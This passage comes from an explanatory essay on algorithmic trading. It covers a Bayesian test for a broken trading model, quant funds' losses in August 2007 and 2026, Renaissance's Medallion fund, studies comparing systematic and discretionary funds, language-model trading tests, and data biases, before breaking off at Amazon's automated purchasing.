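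### Bad luck or a broken model?

Suppose a fund has annual volatility of 10% and a Sharpe ratio of 2, the risk-free rate is zero and returns follow a bell curve. A working model then earns an average of 20% a year, or 1.67% a month, with a monthly standard deviation of $10\%/\sqrt{12}$, or 2.89%. A broken model has the same volatility but loses an average of 2% a month. The manager initially sees a 5% chance that her model is broken, and then it loses 5% in a month.

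A working model would do that badly only about once in eight years, so it is tempting to conclude that this one must be broken. But a broken model would also lose that much in only about one month in seven, and the manager had good reason to think the model worked. Bayes' rule combines these facts. It multiplies the odds she started with by the number of times likelier a 5% loss is from a broken model than from a working one:

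$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\exp\!\left(\frac{(-5-1.67)^2-(-5+2)^2}{2\times 2.89^2}\right)\approx 0.053\times 8.4\approx 0.44.$$

Odds of 0.44 to 1 mean the chance that the model is broken is about 31%. The expected return for the next month is $0.69\times1.67\%-0.31\times2\%$, or about +0.5%, so she should keep trading. If the fund loses another 5%, the odds rise by a factor of 8.4 again, to 3.7 to 1. The chance that the model is broken is then 79%, and the expected return is about −1.2%. She should have stopped when the chance passed 45%, where the expected return is zero.

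The answer depends heavily on the 5% she started with, which nobody can measure well. A manager who started at 1% would reach only 42% after the same two months, and would still expect a small profit from carrying on. Real models also tend to get worse gradually rather than break suddenly, which makes the evidence harder to interpret.

### Extreme months and nervous lenders

Market returns have fat tails, meaning extreme gains and losses are more common than a bell curve implies. The table repeats the calculation with a fat-tailed curve of the same volatility (Student's t with three degrees of freedom).

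| Result | Chance the model is broken, bell curve | Chance the model is broken, fat tails |
|---|---|---|
| One month of −5% | 31% | 33% |
| Two months of −5% | 79% | 82% |
| One month of −10% | 80% | 17% |

When returns have fat tails, a 10% loss in a single month is weaker evidence that a model is broken than a 5% loss, because working and broken models both have an occasional terrible month for reasons unrelated to the quality of their forecasts. If returns followed a bell curve, the manager would stop trading after losing 10%, but with fat tails she would expect to earn about 1% the next month.

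A manager may not be free to wait for prices to recover, however. Suppose a fund has $100 million of capital and $600 million of positions, and its lenders cap its leverage at six. If the positions lose 5%, the fund has $70 million of capital and $570 million of positions, so its leverage is above eight. To get back to six, it has to close $150 million of positions. If prices then recover completely, the fund ends with $92 million instead of $100 million, because it held smaller positions during the recovery.

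The threat of a forced sale can justify cutting positions even when the model is probably fine. Suppose lenders will close the fund in the Bayes example if it falls 10% from where it started, and the forced sale would cost another 20% of its capital. After the first monthly loss of 5%, the chance of reaching that point in the next month is about 4.5%, so the expected cost is 0.9% of capital, more than the 0.5% the manager expects to earn. If she halves every position, she expects to earn only about 0.27%, but the chance of a forced sale falls to about one in 2,000, though it would be higher with fat tails. Halving the positions is therefore better than keeping them all or selling everything.

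### August 2007

Many quantitative funds faced this choice in the week of 6 August 2007. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' own trades, so they simulated a simple strategy on several thousand American shares. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and goes short in those that did better. If $R_{i,t-1}$ is yesterday's return on share $i$, $R_{m,t-1}$ the average return and $N$ the number of shares, the position in each share is

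$$\omega_{i,t}=-\frac{1}{N}\left(R_{i,t-1}-R_{m,t-1}\right).$$

If three shares returned +3%, 0% and −3% yesterday, the positions are −1%, 0% and +1%. The strategy always owns as much as it has sold short, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly affect its returns. It makes money when yesterday's extreme moves partly reverse, much like the toolmaker signal in the first section.

The strategy lost money three days in a row and then had a very large gain. The first row of the table shows its simulated returns. The other rows show those returns after a manager's cuts, ignoring trading costs.

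| What the manager does | 7 Aug | 8 Aug | 9 Aug | 10 Aug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every position | −1.16% | −2.83% | −2.86% | +5.92% | −0.93% |
| Halves them after 8 August | −1.16% | −2.83% | −1.43% | +2.96% | −2.46% |
| Halves them after 9 August | −1.16% | −2.83% | −2.86% | +2.96% | −3.89% |
| Closes them after 9 August | −1.16% | −2.83% | −2.86% | 0% | −6.85% |

The three-day loss of 6.85% was 7.6 standard deviations, measured by the strategy's volatility in 2006. Many real funds also used leverage. Khandani and Lo give the example of a brokerage firm's trading desk with leverage of 8 to 1, which would multiply these returns by four. By the evening of 9 August, a manager there would have been down about 27%. Selling everything then would have made that loss permanent, while keeping every position for one more day would have reduced it to less than 4%. But her lenders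 might not have let her wait.

On 7 and 8 August the main market indexes barely moved. Khandani and Lo think that a large fund or trading desk was rapidly closing a quantitative portfolio, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. Closing such a portfolio means selling the shares it owns and buying back the ones it has sold short. The sales and purchases roughly cancel out across the market, but another fund with the same positions loses on both. Those losses led other funds to cut their positions, which made the losses worse.

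Khandani and Lo stressed that this explanation was tentative and rested on indirect evidence, but their later work with transaction records supports it. In *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (2011), they found signs that trading firms which normally stood ready to buy and sell withdrew capital from 8 August. They also concluded that the turmoil began in July and continued until the end of the year, although the table might suggest that it ended on 10 August.

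The Bayes example leaves out the possibility that the model still works but other funds' sales are temporarily moving prices against it. In that case the manager should expect more losses until the sellers finish, and then unusually high returns. James Simons of Renaissance had correctly diagnosed this by 9 August, when he told investors that the firm had been caught in what looked like a large wave of deleveraging by quantitative funds (Burton, *Renaissance Technologies Hedge Fund Declines 8.7% in August*). But he could not predict from this diagnosis when the price moves would stop.

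### What Renaissance, AQR and Goldman Sachs did

The Renaissance fund open to outside investors, RIEF, lost 8.7% in the first days of August. Medallion lost almost $1 billion, about a fifth of the fund, according to a 2016 Bloomberg article quoted in The Reformed Broker's *The Billion-Dollar Lesson* (2016). In Bloomberg's version, executives were about to sell positions when the market rebounded. Medallion finished the year up 85.9%, and the executives concluded that they shouldn't interfere with the models.

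Gregory Zuckerman's biography of Simons gives a different account. According to Jewish Insider's *In new book, Greg Zuckerman tells the story of hedge fund manager* (2019), Simons did decide to sell shares until the market settled, and some colleagues later complained that the firm would have made more if he hadn't overridden the system. Simons replied that he would do the same again. Zuckerman's account is probably closer to the truth, since he spoke to more than 40 current and former employees and to Simons for over ten hours, and it is hard to see why Simons would defend a sale that never took place.

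In an interview with Ritholtz (2019), Zuckerman said Simons accepted that the firm would probably make money by sticking with its models but worried that it might not survive. Renaissance's leverage could reach ten times or more, and its lenders could get nervous. So Simons was not claiming to forecast prices better than the computer. His reason resembles the one Renaissance later gave regulators for intervening when it thinks risk is much higher than its models estimate, but it is inconsistent with the "never" in his 2014 lecture.

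AQR, another large quantitative manager, also cut its positions, but only mildly. Its flagship hedge fund was down 13% for the month when trading opened on 10 August. Cliff Asness, its co-founder, told a New York Times columnist that what had just happened was impossible in theory, "so if we stuck to the theory, we'd be dead". AQR eventually started buying again at the lower prices, according to the column, reposted by screwsubwalls (2007). About a week later the fund had regained half its loss. According to Time, Asness wrote the following month that fat tails had always affected the size of AQR's bets. This may be one reason a mild cut was enough.

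Goldman Sachs took a different approach after its Global Equity Opportunities fund (GEO) lost almost half its value. On 13 August, Goldman Sachs (2007) announced that it and several outside investors were putting $3 billion into the fund, and that it had reduced risk and leverage in two other funds. GEO's leverage fell from six times to 3.5 times, according to Risk.net's *Goldman Sachs acts to support troubled fund*.

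The new money accounts for nearly all of that cut in leverage. GEO had $3.6 billion of capital before the investment, as Investment Executive reported, so leverage of six meant about $22 billion of positions. With $6.6 billion of capital, leverage of 3.5 allows about $23 billion. Goldman could therefore address concerns about leverage without selling into a falling market. Few hedge funds have a parent company that can do this for them. The fund gained 12% the following week, according to its investors.

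Khandani and Lo concluded that many of the funds that cut positions missed part of the rebound. How much this cost them depended on what they held. *The Black Swan in Quantitative Equity* (Kane and Enos, 2008) describes gains on 10 and 13 August that were smaller than the losses on the 8th and 9th, while AQR's *The August of Our Discontent* (2017) describes an almost full recovery over the next few weeks. None of these accounts compares a real fund's results with what it would have earned by keeping every position, and a fund that had kept them all might have lost its loans before the recovery.

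### How similar models amplify losses

The danger to any one fund depended on how many others held the same positions. Suppose thirty funds each have $1 billion of capital and $6 billion of identical positions, and each must keep its leverage at six. If prices move 1% against them, each fund loses $60 million and must close $300 million of positions, or $9 billion in total. If closing $10 billion moves prices by another 1%, the first round of sales moves them 0.9%, the second 0.81%, and so on, until the original 1% has become 10%. With only ten such funds, the total would be about 1.4%.

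Assets in two common types of quantitative fund had grown by nearly 60% in two years, to $96 billion in June 2007, according to a press report reposted in QuantNet's *How Market Turmoil*. Competition had also reduced the profits from these funds' strategies. Before trading costs, Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 and only 0.15% in 2006. Funds needed more leverage to keep offering the returns investors expected, so the strategies became more fragile as more money flowed into them.

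In August 2007, diversification helped less than managers had hoped. Kane and Enos found that portfolios trading over different time horizons, which were usually weakly correlated, moved together that month, with correlations above 80%. In August 1998, Russia's default caused severe losses at Long-Term Capital Management, a heavily leveraged hedge fund, but the simulated share strategy showed no sign of stress. Khandani and Lo took the difference as evidence that separate parts of the market had become more closely connected.

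Programs can also amplify each other's effects within minutes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered (FOW, *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*). Bad news from Europe had unsettled the markets, and buyers were becoming scarce. Then one institution used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth more than $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator CFTC.

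Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprints the lessons from the official report by CFTC and SEC staff. The staff warned that automatically executing one large sale in a stressed market can cause extreme price movements, especially if the program ignores price. They also said that heavy trading is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb a large order.

Suppose a program sells one contract for every ten that change hands. If other algorithms begin passing the same contracts back and forth, trading volume rises, and the program sells faster even though no new buyers have arrived. A person selling by hand would probably have noticed the price and slowed down, but someone could also have programmed it to pause if the price fell too far.

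Human managers can also crowd into the same trades. In an interview published by AQR, Asness said August 2007 was the only time he thought quantitative funds had caused a radical short-term market move. He argued that outsiders can easily identify quantitative funds as a group, but if human stock-pickers all panicked together, people would just say the market had gone down.

### The losses of 2025 and 2026

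Crowded trades hurt quantitative funds again in June and July 2026. Systematic managers' year-to-date returns fell from 14.4% on 22 June to 10.8% about two weeks later, according to Goldman Sachs figures in *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* (CNA, 2026), a Reuters report from 9 July. It was their worst performance since August 2025. Goldman attributed the losses to bets against some of the most crowded parts of the market while chipmakers' shares were swinging wildly.

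Goldman described the funds as having given back a quarter of the year's returns. The figure is accurate but sounds more alarming than the drawdown was. An investment of $100 had grown to $114.40 and then fell to $110.80, which is a loss of about 3%. If the fund in the Bayes example lost that much in half a month, the chance that its model was broken would rise from 5% to about 17%, and its manager should carry on. (An average of many funds is usually steadier than one fund, so a 3% fall in the average is somewhat stronger evidence than this.)

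RIEF soon benefited from waiting. The fund gained 9.2% in July, more than recovering its losses of the previous six months, and was up 4.5% for the year, according to News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026). If Renaissance had halved the fund's positions at the end of June, it would have been roughly level for the year. Two Sigma's Absolute Return Enhanced gained only 0.6% in July, and a fund at the London firm Qube lost 0.7%.

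The most dramatic loss in July was at Situational Awareness, a discretionary technology fund that had grown to $45 billion. It lost 67% that month as semiconductor shares fell. Its leverage had reportedly reached 400%. If that means its positions were worth four times its capital, a fall of about 17% in their value was enough to cause this loss. The fund had to sell most of its listed shares to repay its banks. Citadel bought a portfolio from it at a discount, and Citadel's equities fund gained 14.2% that month. People chose Situational Awareness's trades, so the case is not evidence against algorithms, but it shows that lenders can force a manager to sell positions she is still confident in.

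Systematic funds can lose money on the same days as human stock-pickers. Goldman found no days between the Covid pandemic and the end of 2025 on which stock-picking, systematic and multi-strategy funds all fell by more than 0.8%, but it found three in 2026, on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week as AI Trades Unwound* (2026). These losses count against News Anyway's earlier suggestion that turbulent markets favour systematic strategies because human managers struggle while algorithms get clear signals. One good month is also weak evidence for that suggestion.

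Dnews' *Goldman Sachs*, citing the bank's research, reports that hedge funds' concentration in the same investments reached a record in the second quarter, and that July was one of their heaviest months of cutting positions in a decade. Many managers were therefore selling in the month RIEF recovered its losses.

### Selling at the bottom, or not surviving

A manager who overrides a model during a crisis has to be right about both when to get out and when to get back in. In August 2007, being out of the market for one day could cost almost 6% before leverage. Managers also tend to act when they are most frightened, which is after the losses. Zuckerman told Ritholtz that when American shares fell about 20% in late 2018, even Simons called the person managing his personal fortune to ask whether they should buy some protection.

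The Reformed Broker concludes from Medallion's recovery that giving up during a fall is "always a wrong move" for most investors, but makes an exception for funds like Medallion that use leverage and have to think about survival. "Always" is too strong even for other investors, because Medallion is famous for having recovered, and fewer people write about the models that kept losing.

The case for cutting positions is that heavy losses can force a fund to sell before its trades make money, even if the model is right. Khandani and Lo describe how Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998. Losses led its lenders to demand more collateral, so the fund had to sell illiquid assets, and those sales caused further losses and further demands for collateral.

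The two arguments are mostly about different decisions. The rebound of 2007 is a good reason not to reject a model's forecasts just because they have recently lost money, but it is a poor reason for a fund with borrowed money to keep all its positions. Simons appears to have been right to give up some profit to reduce the chance of losing the firm, and the market's recovery a few days later does not show that he gave up too much.

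### Rules fixed in advance

A fund can avoid some of the panic by deciding beforehand how it will respond to heavy losses. It might halve every position after a drawdown of 10% and restore them once volatility has returned to normal. Researchers can backtest such a rule. The rule for restoring positions is as important as the one for cutting them, because a frightened manager may otherwise wait for months.

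A written rule can still make a fund sell at the bottom. At leverage of 8 to 1, halving the simulated strategy's positions after 8 August would have reduced its worst loss from about 27% to 22%, but increased its loss over the four days from about 4% to 10%. Accepting the larger four-day loss could be reasonable for a fund whose lenders would act at a 25% loss, but wasteful if its lenders would wait.

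If many funds adopt similar rules, one firm's sales can trigger sales by the others. Khandani and Lo list automatic stop-loss policies among the ways losses spread in August 2007. In the example of the thirty funds, the rule that leverage must stay at six turns a 1% loss into 10%. A fund can reduce this danger by cutting positions gradually as losses grow, rather than all at once at a round number that its rivals may also have chosen. It can also negotiate loans that the lender can't withdraw at short notice.

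Borrowing less from the start protects a fund more reliably. With leverage of 4 to 1 instead of 8 to 1, the simulated strategy would have lost about 14% at its worst point and 2% over the four days, without anyone selling anything. But it would also have earned half as much in the years before, when investors could see more heavily leveraged rivals earning more.

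## Do algorithm-run funds earn more, and at what risk?

Renaissance's Medallion fund averaged 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing year on that measure, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. The article describes a paper by Bradford Cornell, an emeritus finance professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, that tried to explain the record. Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 biography of Jim Simons made the annual figures public. After fees, the fund returned an average of almost 40% a year from 1988 through 2023, according to Oster and Burton (2024) in *The ‘Quant King’ who shook the world of hedge funds*.

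Most other algorithm-run funds, including the ones Renaissance runs for outside investors, have had far more ordinary results, which suggests that automation alone did not produce these returns.

### Medallion's fees and size

In 2020 Renaissance charged Medallion investors up to 5% of their capital each year and up to 44% of the profits. At those maximum rates, if a $100 investment gained 66%, Renaissance would take $5, leaving $61 of the $66 profit, and then 44% of that, or $26.84. The investor would keep $34.16, a return of about 34%. Investors' actual average return after fees was higher, probably because Simons raised the fees to these levels gradually.

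Hardly any other fund could charge this much. At the same rates, a fund that earned 10% in a year before fees would leave its investors with 2.8%.

Since 2005, Medallion's fees have mostly moved money among insiders. Simons stopped taking new money from the fund's clients in 1993 and removed outsiders in 2005, Oster and Burton report. Current and former principals and people related to them own Renaissance Technologies, which exempts some Medallion investors from fees, including employees' retirement accounts. The return before fees is therefore the better measure of how well the computers trade, though an outsider would have kept only the return after fees.

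Simons believed the algorithms would stop working if the fund got too large, so he paid out profits every year and held Medallion at around $10 billion. Without those payouts, $10 billion growing at 66% a year would become about $1.6 trillion in ten years, and the fund would have been trying to buy more shares in many companies than anyone wanted to sell. The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry* puts Medallion's total trading profits since 1988 at $100 billion, but investors could not have earned 66% on an unlimited amount of money.

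### Renaissance's funds for outside investors

In 2020 Medallion gained 76% while the firm's funds for outside investors had double-digit losses. By 17 April the gap was already 17 to 19 percentage points, according to Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It*. Cornell called the gap "really surprising". In his paper he had called the returns of two of the outside funds, RIEF and RIDA, "relatively mundane".

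Both funds did better in 2026. The July figures below come from News Anyway, and the October figures come from Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*. Both outlets relied on unnamed sources.

| Fund | July 2026 | Year to end of July | October 2026 | Year to end of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIEF | +9.2% | +4.5% | +6.0% | +12.3% |
| RIDA | +4.1% | +14% | +4.6% | +22.4% |

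RIEF earned more than its whole gain for the year in those two months and lost about 3% over the other eight. The fund was showing a loss in June but a good year by November. RIDA was steadier, gaining about 12% in the other eight months.

Computers choose the trades in all of these funds, so automation can't explain why Medallion earns so much more. Three other differences probably can, starting with Medallion's much shorter holding periods.

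If a program is right on 51% of its trades and wins or loses the same amount each time, it will lose money in about two years in five if it makes 100 independent trades a year, and in about one year in 45 if it makes 10,000. Real trades are not independent, so the true difference is smaller, but a fund that repeats a small advantage many times a year will have much steadier results than one that waits months to find out whether it was right.

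Steady results also make it safer to borrow. Renaissance expected RIEF's leverage to average about 2.5 to 1. In the same document, it gave no figure for Medallion but warned of "high leverage". Zuckerman has said the firm's leverage could reach ten times or more. Borrowing at that level turns a small, reliable profit into a large return on capital.

The remaining difference is capacity. The outside funds hold positions so large that they can be hard to sell quickly without moving the price. A fund that trades every few hours can't use positions that large.

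Medallion's strategy needs computers because people could not place its trades by hand. But a firm could automate every trade, as Renaissance does for its outside investors, and still lose money in a year when Medallion makes 76%.

### Measuring alpha

Larger samples give a better idea of what a typical algorithm-run fund earns. In *Man vs. Machine* (2017), Harvey, Rattray and colleagues compared more than 9,000 hedge funds from 1996 to 2014. About a quarter were macro funds, which bet on economies through bonds, currencies and other markets, and the rest were equity funds, which mainly trade shares.

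Comparing raw returns would be unfair, because a fund can earn a good return simply by owning shares while the market rises. Harvey and colleagues therefore used a regression to separate each group's alpha from what known market risks would have earned:

$$R_t=\alpha+\sum_i\beta_i F_{i,t}+\varepsilon_t.$$

$R_t$ is the return in month $t$ above the short-term interest rate. Each $F_{i,t}$ is the return on one well-known risk, such as owning American shares, and $\beta_i$ is the funds' exposure to it. $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of a month's return that the risks do not explain, and it averages zero. Suppose a fund earns 6% a year above the interest rate and has an exposure of 0.5 to the share market. If shares earn 8%, 4 points of the fund's return came from the market and the remaining 2 are alpha. An investor could have earned those 4 points cheaply by putting half her money in an index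 fund.

The table gives the results for the average fund of each kind. The last column shows the appraisal ratio, which is alpha divided by the volatility of the return that remains after the adjustment.

| Funds | Return above interest | Alpha | Volatility after adjustment | Appraisal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 5.01% | 4.85% | 10.9% | 0.44 |
| Discretionary macro | 2.86% | 1.57% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
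| Systematic equity | 2.88% | 1.11% | 3.2% | 0.35 |
| Discretionary equity | 4.09% | 1.22% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

All of these returns are after fees and trading costs. Systematic macro funds had a much higher alpha than discretionary ones, but they also took more than twice the risk. If an investor had used borrowed money to raise the discretionary funds' volatility to the same level, their alpha would have been about 3.4% before the cost of borrowing, still below the systematic funds' alpha. The difference in alpha between the two kinds of macro fund is also statistically uncertain. Even with more than 18 years of data, its t-statistic was 1.66, below the usual threshold of 2. Among equity funds the difference was practically zero.

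About two-thirds of the alpha of systematic macro funds comes from one adjustment. Harvey and colleagues included in their regression the return from buying options that pay off when the American share market moves sharply in either direction. These options work like insurance, so they lose money on average. Many systematic macro funds follow price trends and behave a little like the options, so the adjustment adds 3.21 percentage points a year to their alpha. An investor who already owns a lot of shares may well value the protection that much, but one who doesn't need it would benefit less.

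The regression also leaves out a factor for trend following, because academics documented that strategy in futures markets only later. Managers who found it first deserve credit, but investors can now buy simple trend following at low cost, so they shouldn't expect the same alpha in return for hedge fund fees.

All four authors had ties to Man Group, which sells systematic funds. Rattray was its chief investment officer, Sinclair and Van Hemert had worked at its systematic unit AHL, and Harvey advised the firm. They argue that investors' distrust of systematic funds is unjustified, a conclusion that favors the firm's business. But they report more modest numbers than a sales pitch would, and they say that systematic funds are not intrinsically better.

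### Which funds count as systematic?

Harvey and colleagues classified a fund as systematic if its description contained one of six words or word fragments, including "algorithm", "model" and "system". A stock-picker who wrote that she studies companies' business models would have been classified as systematic. Such mistakes mix the two groups and make their results look more alike, which could partly explain the near-tie among equity funds.

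In *Classifying Hedge Fund Strategies with Large Language Models*, Chuang and Kuan (2025) tried to sort funds more accurately by training FinBERT, a language model for financial text, on macro funds that a data company had already labelled. The model correctly labelled 93% of the funds left out of its training. They used it to classify 1,968 hedge funds as systematic and 3,066 as discretionary, then compared the two groups' returns from 1994 to 2015.

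Average returns were nearly identical, but systematic funds had higher Sharpe ratios and higher alphas, including in all four types of equity fund. Chuang and Kuan also tested which individual funds had a positive alpha that was unlikely to be luck, adjusting for the thousands of funds tested. Only 10% to 20% of the funds in each group passed, so a systematic fund chosen at random probably had no alpha that an investor could rely on.

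Better labels may explain why systematic equity funds look better in this comparison than in the earlier one. The samples and methods also differ. Harvey and colleagues kept only larger funds and averaged each group's returns, while Chuang and Kuan analysed each fund separately and required at least three years of results.

The choice of fund mattered more than the choice of category. In Harvey and colleagues' sample, a fund at the 75th percentile of its category had an alpha 5.9 to 10.5 percentage points a year higher than a fund at the 25th. The gap between the average systematic and discretionary macro fund was only 3.3 points. Systematic and discretionary funds also made and lost money at similar times, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 within the macro and equity groups.

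Neither labelling method shows who actually makes the decisions. A fund's description won't mention that a manager cancels trades when she is worried, as executives at Renaissance apparently did in August 2007.

### Mutual funds

Mutual funds are open to the public and disclose more than hedge funds do. Simona Abis and other researchers have used the text of mutual funds' regulatory filings to sort them into quantitative and discretionary groups. Comparisons between the two groups rest on few quantitative funds. *A comparative performance analysis of quantitative and discretionary approaches* (Devresse, 2026) gives one count of 35 in the United States in 2000 and 163 in 2019.

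The results for equity mutual funds are less favourable to algorithms than those for hedge funds. In a master's thesis, *The Impact of Quantitative Methods on the Performance of Equity Mutual Funds*, Fernandes (2019) found that quantitative funds in the United States tended to do worse than others between 2000 and 2015. Growing larger also hurt their performance more than that of other funds, which fits Simons's worry about Medallion.

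Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2026), in *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, looked at what 5,024 American funds owned rather than what funds say about themselves. They trained a neural network to forecast share returns from company data, filings, news and transcripts of calls with investors. Then they checked whether each fund's portfolio gave extra weight to the shares with better forecasts. If the toolmaker from the first section makes up 2% of a fund's benchmark index and 3% of its portfolio, the extra percentage point raises the fund's score when the network forecasts that the share will do well and lowers it when the forecast is poor.

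The highest-scoring tenth of funds beat the lowest-scoring tenth by 2.4% to 3.0% a year after adjusting for risk. When Hu and colleagues replaced the neural network with simpler linear models, or gave it less information, this gap shrank by more than half. Smaller funds tended to score higher.

This is good evidence that the network's forecasts contained useful information, but weaker evidence that machine learning helped the funds. If the network can predict which shares will do well, a fund that owns those shares will do well even if its manager picked them by reading annual reports. Machine-learning strategies usually trade a great deal, yet the highest-scoring funds traded relatively little. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that managers combine the technology with human expertise, but it could also mean that some of those managers were not using such models at all.

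The researchers checked their portfolio score against the work histories of fund companies' employees and found that companies with more AI specialists had higher-scoring funds. But when they included both measures in one analysis, only the portfolio score predicted performance, perhaps because some AI specialists work on marketing or customer service.

### Language models as fund managers

Funds run by newer AI systems, such as Bridgewater's AIA fund, have short track records. Academic researchers have mostly tested language-model strategies on past prices, without real money.

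In *Alpha-R1* (2025), a language model trained to choose among trading signals returned 47.9% on shares in the S&P 500 during 2025, with a maximum drawdown of 16.9%. It returned 40.6% on a group of large Chinese shares. The test lasted only one year, and the Sharpe ratio of 1.62 on the American shares corresponds to a t-statistic of about 1.6, which is too low to rule out luck. A standard reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error and contains no language model, returned 37.6% on the same American shares, so much of the gain may have come from a favourable year or from the way the test worked.

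*AutoScientist-Quant* (2026) shows that good forecasts don't always produce good returns. Its agents design strategies for large Chinese shares, and their forecasts had a correlation of 0.034 with what the shares did next. That correlation is tiny, but it is more than three times the best result from conventional machine learning in the same test. The system's return was 3.5% above the market index. A competing system of agents forecast almost as well, with a correlation of 0.031, but had a return of −0.2%. Trading costs and a few large losses can wipe out the gains from a small forecasting advantage.

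### How fund data mislead

Hedge funds choose whether to report their returns to the databases that researchers use. A fund that is doing badly may stop reporting, and a successful fund that accepts no new investors has little reason to report. Medallion's record, for example, reached the public through a biographer.

Survivorship bias appears when researchers leave out funds that have closed. Suppose 80 funds survive and earn 10% a year, while 20 others lose 15% and shut down. The average fund earned 5%, but a database of only the survivors shows 10%. Harvey and colleagues and Chuang and Kuan reduced this bias by including funds that had closed. But Chuang and Kuan also required three years of returns, which brings some of the bias back because a fund that collapses in its second year never enters their comparison. Harvey and colleagues applied the same requirement when they studied individual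 funds, but not to the averages in the table above.

A firm may also start several strategies with its own money and open only the successful ones to outsiders. Suppose it runs ten strategies for three years, each with an expected return of zero and a volatility of 10% a year. By luck alone, the best of the ten will on average earn about 8.9% a year. If the firm then launches that strategy and adds its early results to a database, investors will see an excellent three-year record, although the strategy's expected return is still zero.

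Firms can have honest reasons to test a strategy privately first. Man Group kept some strategies in-house for years before accepting outside money, according to *Man Group Expands quant powerhouse* (Lovell, 2014). Researchers can limit the bias that private testing creates by ignoring results from before a fund joined the database, as Harvey and colleagues did, or by dropping each fund's first year, as Chuang and Kuan did. Hu and colleagues excluded very small mutual funds and any results from before a fund's official start.

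These biases raise the apparent returns of both kinds of fund, so they distort a comparison only if they affect one kind more. Selective launch probably inflates the returns of systematic funds more, because running fifty programs at once costs a firm far less than employing fifty managers. Outsiders cannot count the abandoned programs, so the size of this effect is hard to estimate.

### Volatility and crises

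Algorithm-run funds are not consistently riskier or safer than others. As the table above shows, systematic macro funds were about twice as volatile as discretionary ones after adjusting for known risks, while systematic equity funds were about a third less volatile. In Chuang and Kuan's data, discretionary funds had more extreme results, especially large losses. Volatility alone would understate the danger of large losses, because a fund that often loses a little can be as volatile as one that loses a lot once a decade.

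How funds perform in a crisis seems to depend on the kind of crisis. Discretionary macro funds did badly in late 2008, largely because they owned shares. Systematic macro funds were less exposed to shares, and their trend following tends to help when prices keep moving in one direction for months.

Among hedge funds that try to avoid any exposure to the share market, systematic funds had trailed discretionary ones since 2018 and did especially badly in the COVID-19 crisis, according to a research note posted by CAIA, a professional association for alternative investments. Renaissance's outside funds fit this pattern with their losses in 2020, but its Medallion fund made money that year. Medallion may have benefited from trading every few hours, which lets a fund adjust to new conditions within days. In August 2007 the danger came from other funds with similar positions, and even Medallion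 lost heavily for a few days.

In October 2026, by contrast, many quantitative funds lost about 1% as semiconductor shares fell, while human-run equity and macro funds generally lost more, according to Hedgeweek.

Algorithms can also perform poorly after changes that cause no panic, such as new accounting rules. Devresse cites research by Dyer and colleagues (2025), who found that quantitative funds fell behind discretionary ones by up to 0.3 percentage points a month after major new accounting standards took effect. For example, if a new rule makes companies count long leases as debt, a chain of shops may appear to owe twice as much. An analyst who has read the rule knows that the business hasn't changed, but a model trained on the old accounts may sell the shares.

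### Leverage without algorithms

A fund can be very risky when people choose its trades. Situational Awareness, a technology fund of this kind, gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and then lost 67% in July. It lost 65% over the whole third quarter and was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026).

Only an investor who was in the fund from January earned that 88.5%. Her $100 grew to $539 by the end of June and then shrank to about $189. If another investor had put in $539 on 1 July, he would also have finished with about $189, and the two together would have lost 41% of the money they put in. A fund's published return can be excellent even when its investors as a group have lost money, because many of them invest after the best months.

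Leverage explains how the fund could lose so much so quickly. If $L$ is a fund's leverage, $r$ the return on its positions and $b$ the interest rate on what it borrows, the return on its capital is

$$R=Lr-(L-1)b.$$

This formula gives the same result whether a person or a program chose the positions, so an algorithm with the same positions and the leverage of 4 that News Anyway reported for Situational Awareness would have lost as much.

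The fund's private investments made its position worse. Before the forced sale, about a third of its holdings consisted mostly of stakes in private companies, above all Anthropic, which are hard to sell quickly. It therefore had to raise cash for its banks mainly by selling listed shares as their prices fell.

A leverage figure alone can also exaggerate the danger. Suppose that for each dollar of capital, a fund owns $1.75 of shares and has sold $0.75 of shares short. Its leverage is 2.5, about the long-term average that Renaissance expected for RIEF. If every share falls 17%, roughly the fall that would explain Situational Awareness's loss, this fund loses about 17%, because it gains on the shares it has sold short. It would lose 42.5% only if the shares it owns fell 17% and the ones it has sold short rose 17%. A fund that borrows only to own more shares has no short positions to offset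 its losses.

One fund is too small a sample for judging human managers in general, and the same is true of Medallion for computers. Other discretionary funds made money in the same month, including Citadel's equities fund. But the case is evidence against the idea that keeping people in charge of trades keeps a fund safe. The fund's founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later told investors that it "should never have been at risk". An investor who joined at the end of June and lost 65% would need a gain of 186% to get her money back. A lower limit on borrowing would have reduced her loss, and people set that limit at both systematic and discretionary funds.

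## How far do algorithms set purchases and prices at large companies?

A hedge fund's algorithm mostly has to accept the market's price and decide how much to buy. A large company's algorithm may also set the price, so the company can profit by forecasting better or by charging customers more. Amazon has moved much of its ordering and pricing to software. Zillow, an American property website, bought thousands of homes at prices based on its own forecasts. Many American landlords set rents with software from RealPage.

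### Amazon's "Hands off the Wheel"

Amazon used to rely on vendor managers to buy from its suppliers. The manager for Tide detergent worked out how much to stock in each warehouse, when it should arrive and how much to pay, and then negotiated with the brand. In 2012 senior executives began to ask whether software could do this work, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an extract from a book by Alex Kantrowitz.

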